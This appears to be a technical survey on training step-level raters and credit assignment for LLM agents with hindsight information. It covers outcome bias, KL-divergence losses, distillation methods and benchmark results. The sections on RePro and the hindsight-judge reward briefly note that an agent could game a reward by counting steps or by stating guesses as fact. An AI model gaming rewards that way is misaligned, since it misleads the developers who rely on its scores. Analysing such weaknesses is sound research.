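HISR adds up the ratios within a segment, multiplies the sum by the segment's reward and rescales the results. Summing the ratios favors long segments. For example, five routine turns with a ratio of 1 outweigh a single decisive turn with a ratio of 3. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to merge repeated trial and error into one segment, which makes that segment longer.

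The results are nevertheless good. VirtualHome, like ALFWorld, consists of simulated household tasks, and all scores are out of 100.

| Rewards | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither segments nor hindsight weights | 78.4 | 53.4 | 63.7 |
| Segments only | 80.6 | 55.1 | 63.7 |
| Hindsight weights only | 82.1 | 57.9 | 69.1 |
| Both | 83.6 | 59.1 | 69.1 |

The hindsight weights helped more than the segments on all three benchmarks. On WebShop, GPT-4o did not divide about 89% of attempts into segments, so HISR rewarded individual turns. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 134 games, in which case adding the weights to the segments would have gained four games.

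One likely reason for the improvement is that the reward model alone gave about two thirds of the reward to late segments. For one attempt to clean a bowl and return it to the fridge, it gave 0.118 to taking the bowl out and 0.681 to putting it back. The weights changed these to 0.205 and 0.589, which seems more sensible, though no one knows the right numbers.

### The same attempts, with and without the answer

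Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of what a teacher needs to know in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. Their student is a policy rather than a rater. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews each step of the student's attempts and, for each serious mistake, writes a one-sentence criticism and a better action. The student then learns to produce both after a message saying that its last action was wrong. Training on both worked better than training on the corrected action alone in all eight combinations of model and environment, by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

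For the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the reviewer normally reads the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden scenario. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues had it review the same attempts without this information, and trained new students on the results. The table gives the students' success rates in percent.

| Student | Before training | Reviewer without the information | Reviewer with it |
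|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

Without the information, success was 7.5 points lower on average, although the students still improved on where they had started.

In both versions of this comparison, the reviewer reads the conversation only up to the step under review and doesn't see the verdict. The test therefore isolates the value of knowing what the task requires and doesn't test hindsight about the ending. It measures the trained students' performance on 60 held-out tasks, with 16 attempts each, so it doesn't directly show how many of the reviewer's labels were correct.

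Knowing the reference may also narrow what the reviewer looks for. Under its instructions, even helpful lookups and confirmations aren't critical unless a checked action requires them, and training leaves out steps that aren't critical. An agent that checks a fare's conditions and finds nothing wrong may therefore get no credit for checking, whereas the *SWEET-RL* critic can in principle reward the question itself.

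### How outcome bias reaches the student

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how things turned out. In the extreme case, a judge ignores the step entirely and gives it 0.9 if the attempt succeeded and 0.3 if it failed. If the chance of success from a prefix is q, a student trained with squared error learns the average label:

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

Suppose the flight agent enters the wrong month. The website displays the month in large print, so the agent usually notices and corrects the mistake, and its chance of passing falls only from 0.95 to 0.8. The student learns to score this mistake 0.78. It would give the same score to an excellent search that raised the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.8.

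More data won't fix this. Say that a careful judge would give the mistake 0.2, and that the student's score is the average of n labels. Its expected squared error is

(0.78 − 0.2)² + 0.6² × 0.8 × 0.2 / n ≈ 0.336 + 0.058/n

The error is 0.394 with one label and 0.337 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.336. More attempts only reduce the noise around the labels' average of 0.78. They don't help estimate the step's actual quality of 0.2, because the labels don't depend on it.

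This judge does little harm if the scores are used only for forecasting. Subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.8, the correct chance of success. But copying the outcome to every step would have given the same forecast without running a judge.

Real judges probably respond to both the step and the ending, and this mixture is harder to correct. Suppose a label is a weighted average of the step's quality and the outcome, with weight w on the outcome. Choosing the wrong month has a quality of 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of success. A sensible attempt to rescue a nearly hopeless booking has a quality of 0.6 and a 0.1 chance of success. Once w exceeds about 0.36, the student ranks the mistake above the rescue. At w = 0.5, the mistake scores 0.5 and the rescue scores 0.35. Rescaling the final scores cannot restore the right order, because the student has learned only the mixture.

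### Hiding the result, voting and rubrics

Withholding the verdict helps only if the judge can't work it out. If the judge in the example guesses the outcome correctly 90% of the time from the later steps, the student's score for entering the wrong month falls only from 0.78 to 0.74. The web instructions in *Critic Experience Bank* don't provide a verdict, but they define a productive step partly by whether progress followed and an unproductive one partly by whether the trajectory went off track. Both criteria let the ending affect the labels. (A later section covers experiments with judges that don't know the outcome.)

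*Beyond Corrected Actions* cuts off the attempt at the step under review, so later luck can't affect the label. This also removes useful facts from later pages, and a reference answer can replace only some of them. References also introduce errors when a task has several good solutions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the reference actions and told it to accept reasonable alternatives when judging steps. It agreed with the benchmarks' rules on 74% to 82% of steps, and most of the disagreements were over steps that the rules had rejected. They point out that one can't tell from this agreement rate which labels are better.

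Voting reduces random errors but not ones the votes share. If five independent votes are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If the ending misleads the judge about a step so that each vote is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. In *Critic Experience Bank*, voting helped only a little. With one retrieved example of each type, using five votes instead of one lowered GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.194 to 0.182 and made no difference for GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-Next. With two examples of each type, it lowered GPT-5.4's ECE from 0.204 to 0.176.

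A rubric can define what counts as a mistake, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, when the reviewer had the privileged information, detailed instructions raised the students' success by an average of 2.7 points compared with simply asking whether the step was a mistake. Most of that gain came from the weakest student. Without the privileged information, detailed instructions added only about 1 point.

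A more promising rule in the reviewer's instructions for WebShop requires every criticism to rest on what the agent could see on its screen and forbids any mention of the target product. This should make the criticisms easier for a student to learn from, although the reviewer can still use its hidden knowledge to decide which steps to criticize.

### Removing a step's result and trying again

An intervention can test a label directly. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) uses this approach for agents that manage a long-term memory. On each turn of a long conversation, the agent decides whether to write an entry, merge it into an existing one or do nothing. Later, a fixed language model retrieves entries to answer questions about the conversation and cites the entries it used.

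A judge that only observes would credit every entry cited in a correct answer. In calibration tests, the answering model had cited every entry whose deletion made a correct answer wrong, but only 65% of cited entries had this effect. Jia and colleagues therefore delete a cited entry, then repeat the retrieval and the question. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the entry gets a credit of 1. If the answer stays correct, the entry gets 0.6, and a retrieved but uncited entry gets 0.3. If deleting an entry makes a wrong answer correct, the entry gets −1.

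Ordinary questions are poor tests because several parts of a conversation often support the same answer. Deleting one part then has so little effect that the researchers estimate it would take about 340 repetitions to detect. They instead generate questions that only one turn can answer. Removing that turn made the answer wrong 98.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the benchmark's own questions, so a single repetition is usually enough.

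The table shows the accuracy of trained memory policies on two benchmarks of long conversations.

| Source of credit | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy only | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| Retrievals and citations | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Retrievals, citations and deletion tests | 77.5% | 79.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the use of the deletion results. When Jia and colleagues shuffled those results on LoCoMo, accuracy was 70.5%, about the same as without them, so the gain depends on crediting the right entries, not just on larger rewards. The LoCoMo test covers 975 questions but only five conversations. The full method did beat the strongest outside system on all five.

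They also train a critic that scores memory operations using information available when the agent makes the decision. Deleting the entries this critic scored highest reduced accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for random entries and 0.8 for the lowest-scored. An earlier version of the critic matched the ranking of its training labels reasonably well but failed this deletion test, so a critic can evidently reproduce its teacher's labels without learning which steps matter.

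The deletion test has limits too. About 32% of deletions had no effect on the answer, mostly because another entry contained the same information. Two duplicates can each look unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them. The test also removes only the finished entry. If the agent had never written that entry, it might have recorded the fact later anyway. Jia and colleagues checked this on 300 operations by skipping each one and replaying what followed, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 with their credits. They explicitly don't claim to measure an operation's true contribution.

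Memory is unusually easy to test, since deleting an entry and asking again takes little effort and is reversible. Testing the choice of the $240 fare would require restoring the booking site to its earlier state. Zhang warns that giving a model the earlier text again doesn't restore the environment, and recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much the results vary without any intervention.

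Developers can also use restored states to measure outcome bias directly. They can save the state just after the agent enters the wrong month, run the rest of the task many times, and have the judge label that step in every finished attempt. If the label averages 0.9 in successful attempts and 0.3 in failed ones, the 0.6 difference must come from what the judge read after the step. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because one continuation can reveal a relevant fact that another doesn't. But for a step whose circumstances are already clear, such as entering a wrong month that is displayed in large print, nearly all of it would be bias.

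## How is a judgement made with hindsight transferred to a rater without it?

Suppose the flight agent picks a fare without opening its conditions. In half of such attempts, later pages show that the airline refunds in cash, and a hindsight teacher rates the chance of passing at 0.99. In the other half, they show that it refunds only in vouchers, and the teacher rates the chance at 0.40. The student rater reads only the prefix, so it must give both cases the same score. The training objective determines that score, and several common objectives don't lead to the average of the teacher's ratings.

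### What each loss teaches

Here, q is the teacher's rating, s is the student's score, and E is an average over all attempts that share the prefix. If the teacher's ratings are accurate, 69.5% of these attempts pass, so a calibrated forecast is 0.695.

The usual loss for probabilities is cross-entropy:

L = −E[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)]

The teacher's rating affects this loss only through its average, E[q]. The derivative with respect to s is −E[q]/s + (1 − E[q])/(1 − s), which is zero when s = E[q] = 0.695. Minimizing squared error gives the same score, but minimizing absolute error gives the median, which in this example can be any score from 0.40 to 0.99.

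These results assume soft labels, meaning that the student trains on the ratings themselves. Developers often convert ratings to hard labels first, for example 1 if the rating is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Half the labels in the example are then 1, and the student learns 0.5, which is how often the teacher approves of the step. If the lower rating were 0.55 instead of 0.40, every label would be 1 and the student would learn to output 1. (Drawing each hard label at random, with probability q of a 1, brings the average back to 0.695 but adds noise.)

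Suppose that, among partial trajectories that look the same, hindsight gives half a score of 99% and the other half 40%. Cross-entropy trains a language model that writes its score as text to write "99%" half the time and "40%" half the time. Each score is then 29.5 percentage points away from the correct forecast, which is the average, 69.5%. To get that forecast, a developer has to sample several scores and average them, or compute the average from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible scores.

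Pairwise ranking trains on two prefixes at a time. If the teacher rated h₁ above h₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(f(h₁) − f(h₂))

where f is the student's score, which can be any number. At the minimum, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds that the teacher prefers h₁. The student therefore learns how often the teacher prefers one prefix to another, but not by how much. Compare the prefix in the example with one that always gets 0.60. Each wins half the comparisons, so they end up with equal scores, although their average ratings are 0.695 and 0.60. Zhou, Cao and Ye's Prefix Utility Model largely avoids this because its developers average over many continuations before they form the pairs. Ranking also leaves the overall level of the scores open, since adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the loss. A developer who wants to stop attempts with less than a 20% chance of passing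 would have to calibrate the scores separately.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it matters whether the teacher's or the student's distribution comes first. Forward KL puts the teacher first:

KL(q ‖ s) = q log(q/s) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − s)]

This is the cross-entropy loss minus the teacher's own entropy, which the student can't change. The best score is therefore 0.695 again.

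Reverse KL puts the student first. Averaged over the teacher's ratings, it is

E[KL(s ‖ q)] = s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s) − s E[log q] − (1 − s) E[log(1 − q)]

Its derivative is

log[s/(1 − s)] − E[log(q/(1 − q))]

which is zero when the student's log-odds equal the average of the teacher's log-odds. The log-odds of 0.99 are 4.595 and those of 0.40 are −0.405, so the average is 2.095. Converting back gives s = 1/(1 + e^−2.095) ≈ 0.89. Only 69.5% of attempts with this prefix pass, so the student's forecast is about 20 percentage points too high.

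Averaging log-odds, as reverse KL does, gives extreme ratings much more influence. Raising the higher rating from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the forward-KL score only from 0.695 to 0.70, but it moves the reverse-KL score from 0.89 to 0.96. Hindsight teachers are especially prone to extreme ratings because they often know how the attempt ended. If a teacher gives 0.99 after every pass and 0.01 after every fail, a prefix that leads to a pass 70% of the time gets 0.70 with forward KL and 0.86 with reverse KL.

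Recalibrating the scores afterward doesn't always fix this, because the two directions of KL can rank prefixes differently. A second prefix that the teacher always rates 0.80 gets a score of 0.80 with either direction. It ranks above the prefix in the example with forward KL and below it with reverse KL. The two directions are guaranteed to agree if the teacher always gives the same prefix the same rating, but a teacher with hindsight often doesn't.

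Reverse KL is still common in distillation, partly because developers can estimate it from text the student has already written, using only the two models' probabilities for that text. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, found a separate problem with it when the student is a policy. A small step toward the teacher can make the student worse, even if the teacher earns a higher average reward. They illustrate this with an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. The table adds invented probabilities to their example and shows how a small, idealized update (a natural-gradient step) changes the student, per unit of step size.

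| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with reverse KL | Change with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.77 | −0.55 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.48 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.525 | −0.10 | +0.125 |

The student uses the mediocre action 12 times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL corrects that mismatch so strongly that most of the freed probability goes to the bad action. Forward KL moves the student in a straight line toward the teacher, so the student's reward rises whenever the teacher's is higher. Agrawal and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for forward cross-entropy under standard assumptions about small updates. They report that their method, DistIL, outperformed reverse-KL self-distillation on scientific, coding and mathematical problems.

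This result doesn't directly apply to raters, because a rater's verdict receives no reward from an environment. The argument against reverse KL for raters is the miscalibration described above, which arises only when the teacher has information that isn't in the prefix.

### Reverse KL in a judge

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses reverse KL to train judges that compare two responses to a prompt. The work doesn't concern agents. The privileged information is a human annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of why one response is better. The teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher receives the explanation. The student generates its own judgement, and the loss pulls its probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.

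The explanation mostly changes which criteria the judge applies. In a sample of 102 judgements, the tokens that named and defined criteria were 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the loss. In one case, the explanation contained the phrase "correctly includes", and the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97 as the next criterion, while the student spread its probability over several criteria. Elsewhere, the explanation made the teacher less certain. For one story, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as a criterion, while the teacher spread its probability over several alternatives.

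Hong and colleagues ranked the tokens in each judgement by how much the explanation reduced the teacher's uncertainty, and excluded the top 70% from the loss. The table gives average accuracy on two benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the final verdict | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| Distillation at every token | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Distillation at the remaining 30% of tokens | 79.0 | 82.5 |

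For the larger model, the explanations gave no overall advantage until the researchers dropped the tokens where the teacher had become most certain. The gain came from the choice of tokens, since keeping a random 30% scored 79.6% and keeping the 30% where the teacher had become most certain scored 79.2%. The gain was largest on subjective questions. On one of the two mathematics tests, reinforcement learning scored 87.4%, higher than both forms of distillation.

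Hong and colleagues suggest that a very certain teacher leads the student to memorize particular wordings. The algebra above offers another explanation. With more than two options, reverse KL leads the student to

s(y) ∝ exp(E[log q(y)])

so an option that the teacher nearly rules out after one explanation gets little probability overall, even if the teacher often favors it after others. Leaving out the tokens where the teacher is newly certain would remove many of these vetoes. A comparison with forward KL could help to separate the two explanations, but their experiments don't include one.

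### Cross-entropy with a successful ending in view

*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) applies cross-entropy to agents. It starts from on-policy distillation, in which a student agent acts and a teacher model, usually larger, scores every token the student wrote using the teacher's own probabilities for that token. The teacher reads only the history up to that token, so it is a prefix-only scorer, though it scores tokens instead of steps.

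In their tests, the student agent kept hedging and searching until it ran out of turns, and the teacher's scores did little to discourage this. Yet the teacher could often finish the task itself. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, they compared the two models from states late in the student's attempts where the models disagreed most. The student succeeded in 18.6% of cases, and the teacher succeeded in 27.5% when it took over. Their method, Rollout-to-Scorer Distillation (R2S), is meant to transfer this ability to the scores.

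1. The untrained student attempts the training tasks, and the system finds the turn in each attempt where its reasoning differs most from what the teacher would write.
2. The teacher takes over from that state eight times.
3. A vote among the takeovers or a judge model decides which of them succeeded, without access to the task's reward, and the system keeps the shortest successful one.
4. The teacher scores the rest of the student's original attempt with this takeover in its context.
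5. A copy of the teacher learns to give the same scores without the takeover.
6. The copy, now frozen, replaces the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

The loss in the fifth step is

L = E[CE(T₀(· | τ, h), T(· | h))]

where CE is cross-entropy, T₀ is the original teacher, T is the copy, τ is the takeover and h is the history. The copy therefore learns the average of the informed scores. The student agent then trains with reverse KL, but by this point that causes no distortion of the kind derived above, because the copy gives only one distribution for each history.

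The table shows the success rates, in percent, of a 4-billion-parameter student with a 9-billion-parameter teacher.

| Teacher | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.8 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Fine-tuned on its own successful takeovers | 76.8 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the informed scores (R2S) | 81.9 | 55.9 | 47.8 |

Roughly half to two thirds of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the takeovers, and the informed scores added another 5 to 9 points. On tasks held out from the fine-tuning, the copy's scores were closer to the informed ones than the original teacher's were, so at least part of the hindsight transferred. R2S also helped without a larger model's knowledge. When the 4-billion-parameter model was its own teacher, the student's success rate on WebShop was 58.1% with R2S and 33.3% without it.

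The takeover shows how the task could have ended from that state, not how the student's attempt did end, so the student's later luck can't bias the scores. But the takeover also reveals information the student may not have, such as which cupboard the mug is in, and this can lower the teacher's scores for searching even when the student needs to search. With the takeover in context, the teacher's probabilities for the student's hedging and searching words fell by 6% to 17%, compared with 4% to 5% for the rest of the student's reasoning and less than 1% for its actions. Discouraging searching happened to help in these environments because the students searched too much. With R2S, searching turns in ALFWorld fell from 15.9 to 11.4 per attempt and success rose. An agent that has to look up a customer's record before issuing a refund might instead learn to skip a necessary check.

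### Paying the student for the right label

Reinforcement learning removes the need for a differentiable loss. The student writes a verdict, and a judge with hindsight pays it according to how good the verdict was. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, tried this on ALFWorld as an alternative to their main method. The student, Qwen3 1.7B, read a prefix and wrote a short reason and a label for the latest step (negative, neutral or positive). The judge, Qwen3 32B, read the whole trajectory and its outcome and returned a reward of about

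- 0.8 if the label was right in hindsight,
- 0.2 if it was one category off,
- −0.8 if it was the opposite of the right one,
- −1 if the answer wasn't in the required format.

A student that maximizes expected reward always gives the label that pays best, so it learns a decision and not a probability. Suppose that in hindsight the step is positive in 60% of attempts with a given prefix and negative in the other 40%. The label "positive" earns 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average, and "neutral" earns 0.2. The student should therefore answer "neutral", which is never the right label. "Positive" becomes the better answer only when the step turns out positive more than 62.5% of the time. With cross-entropy, the student would have learned the 60% and the 40%. (A reward such as 1 − (s − z)², where s is a numerical score and z is the hindsight label as a number, would make the average the best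 answer here too.)

The judge also adds about 0.2 when later events support the student's reason and subtracts about 0.2 when the reason contradicts the facts. A generic reason gets neither. The student therefore gains on average by stating a guess about the future as fact if such guesses are right more than half the time. The definition of "positive" also depends on later events, because it includes gathering information "later used to advance".

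Wang and colleagues report that the student improved during this training but was of little use afterward. When they used its labels as rewards to train an agent, the training became unstable, and when they only showed the agent the student's assessments, the gains didn't last. They plot these results but don't give numbers. They blame a mismatch between the fixed trajectories the student learned from and the agent's changing behavior.

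The main method, Self-Guide, has no hindsight teacher. The agent writes an assessment of its own progress before each action, and training converts the assessment into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. On ALFWorld, with the same 1.7-billion-parameter model as the agent, success was 72.7% with GRPO alone, 81.3% when the agent also wrote assessments, and 89.8% when these counted as rewards. On WebShop, success depended on when the assessments counted as rewards. It was 39.7% when they counted from the start, 49.2% when they never counted, and 56.3% when they were phased in and then out again.

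Self-Guide's success doesn't confirm the explanation for the other method's failure, because Self-Guide changes both the source of the labels and the prefixes. The reward scheme may also have contributed to that failure, since a rater that answers "neutral" whenever it is unsure provides little guidance. A cleaner test would keep the hindsight judge and retrain the student on fresh trajectories from the current agent.

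### Aligning progress estimates

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes RePro, a system in which the same model estimates progress with and without hindsight. Before each action, the agent estimates what percentage of the task it has completed. After the attempt, it reads the whole trajectory and the result and writes a new estimate for every step. Training rewards the agent when the estimates it made during the attempt match the ones it made afterwards.

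Ma and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.1 for online estimates, without examples, lowered its success rate on WebShop from 42.8% to 36.3%. Showing the model example trajectories with retrospective estimates raised the rate to 47.3%. But the same examples with random numbers and made-up reasons gave 45.3%, so less than half of that gain came from the estimates.

RePro begins with a warm-up phase in which DeepSeek-V4 writes retrospective estimates for successful attempts, and the agent learns through cross-entropy to produce those numbers as it acts. Leaving out the failures makes the targets too optimistic. In the flight example, most passing attempts were rated 0.99, so a student trained only on passing attempts would learn an average of 0.82 instead of 0.695.

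Reinforcement learning follows. For an attempt with T steps, a retrospective estimate p and an online estimate p̃ at a given step earn

r = (0.2/T) × max(0, 1 − |p − p̃|)

This is an absolute error, so the best online estimate is the median of the retrospective ones. A second reward is 0.3 times the correlation between the online and retrospective estimates over an attempt. Correlation ignores the level of the estimates and depends only on their shape, which is often trivial. In successful WebShop attempts by the trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents, the step number alone explained about 95% and 97% of the variation in the retrospective estimates, so an agent could earn nearly all of this reward by counting steps. The prompt for the retrospective estimates also includes the online ones, so the two may agree because the retrospective estimates are copies.

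The full reward also includes terms for increases in retrospective progress and for the final result. The table shows the best success rate (%) on WebShop during training.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online estimates, outcome reward only | 73.4 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| Warm-up, then outcome reward only | 75.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| RePro | 81.6 | 83.6 | 84.4 |

The improvement looks real, since over three runs with the smallest model RePro averaged 76.2% and the version in the first row averaged 65.8%. But no experiment removes only the agreement rewards, so the gain may come from the reward for retrospective progress. The agreement rewards probably contributed little, since they add at most 0.5 per attempt and Ma and colleagues' analysis counts an attempt as successful at a final reward of 9 or more.

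It also isn't clear that the online estimates became more accurate. Ma and colleagues measured how much higher the estimates were in successful attempts than in failed ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 19.3 percentage points with RePro and about zero for the baseline. However, the baseline's figure comes from online estimates, while RePro's comes from retrospective ones, which the agent wrote after learning the result. Instructing the agent to end its estimates near 100 if it succeeded should produce a gap even if the agent got no better at judging prefixes.

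### Rules transfer better than facts

A student model can reproduce a hindsight judgement only as far as the information in the partial trajectory allows. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained a small student model to read a task and write advice for an agent that stays unchanged. The teacher saw the graded answers and the agent's attempts under several strategies, while the student saw only the task. On 500 held-out WebShop tasks, the advice raised the agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%.

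Koyluoglu found that rules shared by many tasks, such as which instruction fixes which kind of failure, transferred well. A fact about one task helped only if the student could read it in the task itself, such as the size and color in a shopping request. Koyluoglu cites an earlier self-distillation study in which a student could similarly absorb a system prompt but not the answer to a single problem.

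In the flight example, "open the conditions before paying" is a rule, and a rater can learn to give low scores to payments that ignore it, but "this airline refunds only in vouchers" is a fact about one booking. When a forecaster trained with cross-entropy misses this fact, the resulting error is part of the error floor that no training can remove. The other objectives add further errors, such as the 0.89 from reverse KL.

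The teacher's hindsight can do more harm when the teacher writes out its reasons. A student trained to imitate sentences such as "the confirmation page shows that the ticket is non-refundable" will write them at prefixes where no confirmation page exists yet. It then bases its score on the invented fact, so the same prefix gets 0.40 after one invented sentence and 0.99 after another, though nothing in the prefix supports either score. A developer can reduce the problem by having the teacher cite only what the prefix contains, or by training the student on the ratings alone.

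It may also help to restrain the teacher. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, studied policies for customer-service and travel-planning agents, with the actions of a stronger model as the privileged information. They found that this information can move the teacher so far from the student that the student has trouble learning from it. Their teacher therefore maximizes

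R − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

where R is the task reward, π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student and β sets the size of the penalty. The student trains at the same time, on the teacher's attempts. In early experiments, training the teacher first and the student afterward worked less well. Feng and colleagues' experiments, in which most of the gain depended on training the teacher, point the same way. A comparable penalty for a hindsight rater would discourage ratings that no reader of the prefix could arrive at, though none of these experiments tests that on raters.

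### Prefixes the student hasn't seen

Even a student that has learned the right average can fail on unfamiliar prefixes. If it trained on an agent that always compared several airlines, it may have no sound basis for scoring an agent that goes straight to one. DAgger, the algorithm behind Agrawal and colleagues' method, addresses this long-standing problem in imitation learning by letting the learner act and asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. A rater could similarly be retrained on the current agent's attempts, with a hindsight teacher providing the labels. Choudhury retrains a rater this way, but with outcome labels.

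It is unclear how often this is necessary. Wang and colleagues think their rater failed because it had learned from fixed trajectories. But the scorer in R2S also learned from fixed trajectories, all from the untrained student, and it stayed frozen for 150 training steps while the student changed a great deal. It still beat the original teacher in all 12 combinations of models and environments. Several differences between the systems could explain this. R2S starts from a competent scorer with at least 4 billion parameters and adjusts it in a single pass over the data, while Wang and colleagues' rater has 1.7 billion parameters. The R2S scorer also provides a full distribution over tokens, while the other rater provides one of three labels. And the R2S student trains to match its scorer's probabilities, which leaves it less room to drift away from the scorer than an agent that only collects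 rewards.

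## Why hide the outcome if it is known during training?

By the time a developer updates the policy, the attempt is over, so a model that sees how it ended can judge every step. Training a separate student rater that never sees the ending seems to add computation and discard useful information. Several methods published in 2026 do without the student and use hindsight to compute credit directly.

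### Weighting actions by how likely they look afterward

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ratio of an action's probability given the outcome to its probability without knowledge of the outcome. Its method, HCAPO, uses the policy itself to estimate this ratio, while HISR trains a separate model to estimate a similar one.

1. The policy attempts a task several times, as in GRPO.
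2. For each action, the policy reads the history again with a successful final result added to its prompt. The system records the average probability per token that the policy now gives to the action it took.
3. The system divides this score by the average score of all the actions in the attempt and clips the result to get a weight.
4. It multiplies the weight by the attempt's final reward, discounted for the distance to the end.
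5. It normalizes these products within the group and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage. In successful attempts it drops any negative correction.

The third step replaces the action's ordinary probability with an average over the attempt. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that HCAPO therefore never scores the action in its original context. This can matter a lot. The table uses the chances from the original flight example and assumes that the hindsight probabilities are exact and that the agent always pays after choosing the refundable fare.

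| Action in a successful booking | Ordinary probability | Probability given a pass | Exact ratio | HCAPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good search | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.79 |
| Choose the refundable fare | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Pay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

HCAPO's weights reverse the order. Paying gets the most credit because it is the obvious action with or without hindsight. RELACE fixes this by scoring every action both with and without hindsight and using the ratio of the two scores as the weight. It then compares the weighted rewards of actions that agents took from the same state. Chakrabarti and Indurthi call the weights a measure of relevance, not causal contribution.

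Both methods multiply the weight by the final reward, which is 0 for a failed attempt, so the weight on the $240 fare has no effect, however suspicious that fare looks in hindsight. RELACE can still penalize the choice by comparing it with what other attempts did on the same page, but that comparison doesn't use the failed attempt's hindsight scores.

### Measuring progress toward a known answer

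Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give credit to tool calls in long web searches. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far, and the system computes the average log-probability per token that this model gives to the correct answer. Let d_k be the negative of that number after k calls, plus a small constant. It measures how far the model still is from predicting the answer. The credit for the next call is

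δ_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

A call that reduces d from 0.2 to 0.1 gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. One that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only 0.02, although the log-probability rises by the same amount in both cases. The credits add up to log(d_0/d_T), where T is the number of calls, so an agent can't increase the total by adding useless searches.

A search often returns only links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore average each call's credit with that of the next few calls. They add the result to the GRPO advantage and give calls near the end an extra share of the outcome. Each call keeps its own credit, so the forecasts don't cancel as they do with potential-based rewards. Training may therefore favor calls that make the answer predictable over calls that help the agent find it.

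On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, training raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include whatever outcome rewards alone would have achieved. The method also requires a short reference answer, which a task like booking a flight doesn't have when many fares are acceptable.

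### The same action with and without hindsight

Two other methods compare the probability of each token in the agent's action with and without hindsight. Let Δ be the log-probability with hindsight minus the log-probability without it, and let A be the GRPO advantage. SERL, from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, changes the advantage to

Ã = A[(1 − λ) + λw], where w = clip(exp(sign(A)Δ))

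*StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) uses a slightly different curve for w and then evens out the size of the changes across steps.

Suppose that a failed booking has an advantage of −1, and that hindsight lowers the probability of choosing the $240 fare from 0.25 to 0.05 and raises the probability of the good search from 0.5 to 0.7. With SERL's initial settings (λ = 0.5 and weights limited to between 0.8 and 1.2), the fare gets −1.1 and the search gets −0.9, so the search is still penalized, but less. Li and colleagues limited the adjustment on purpose, because a policy that imitates a better-informed teacher may learn to act on information it won't have. In SERL, the reward therefore determines the direction of the update, and hindsight mostly adjusts its size. Both methods also phase out the adjustment over the first 50 training steps.

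StepOPSD shows the teacher a successful attempt from the same group, or just the pass/fail result if there isn't one. SERL's main results use only the environment's immediate response to the action. A rater that scores completed steps already has that response in its prefix, so SERL's gains are poor evidence that the teacher needs to see the final outcome. Li and colleagues compared five kinds of feedback, including the rest of the attempt and a successful example, and found that relevant, well-placed feedback worked better than longer or more privileged context.

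The table shows the reported success rates in percent.

| Method | Model size | Benchmark | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 91.4 |
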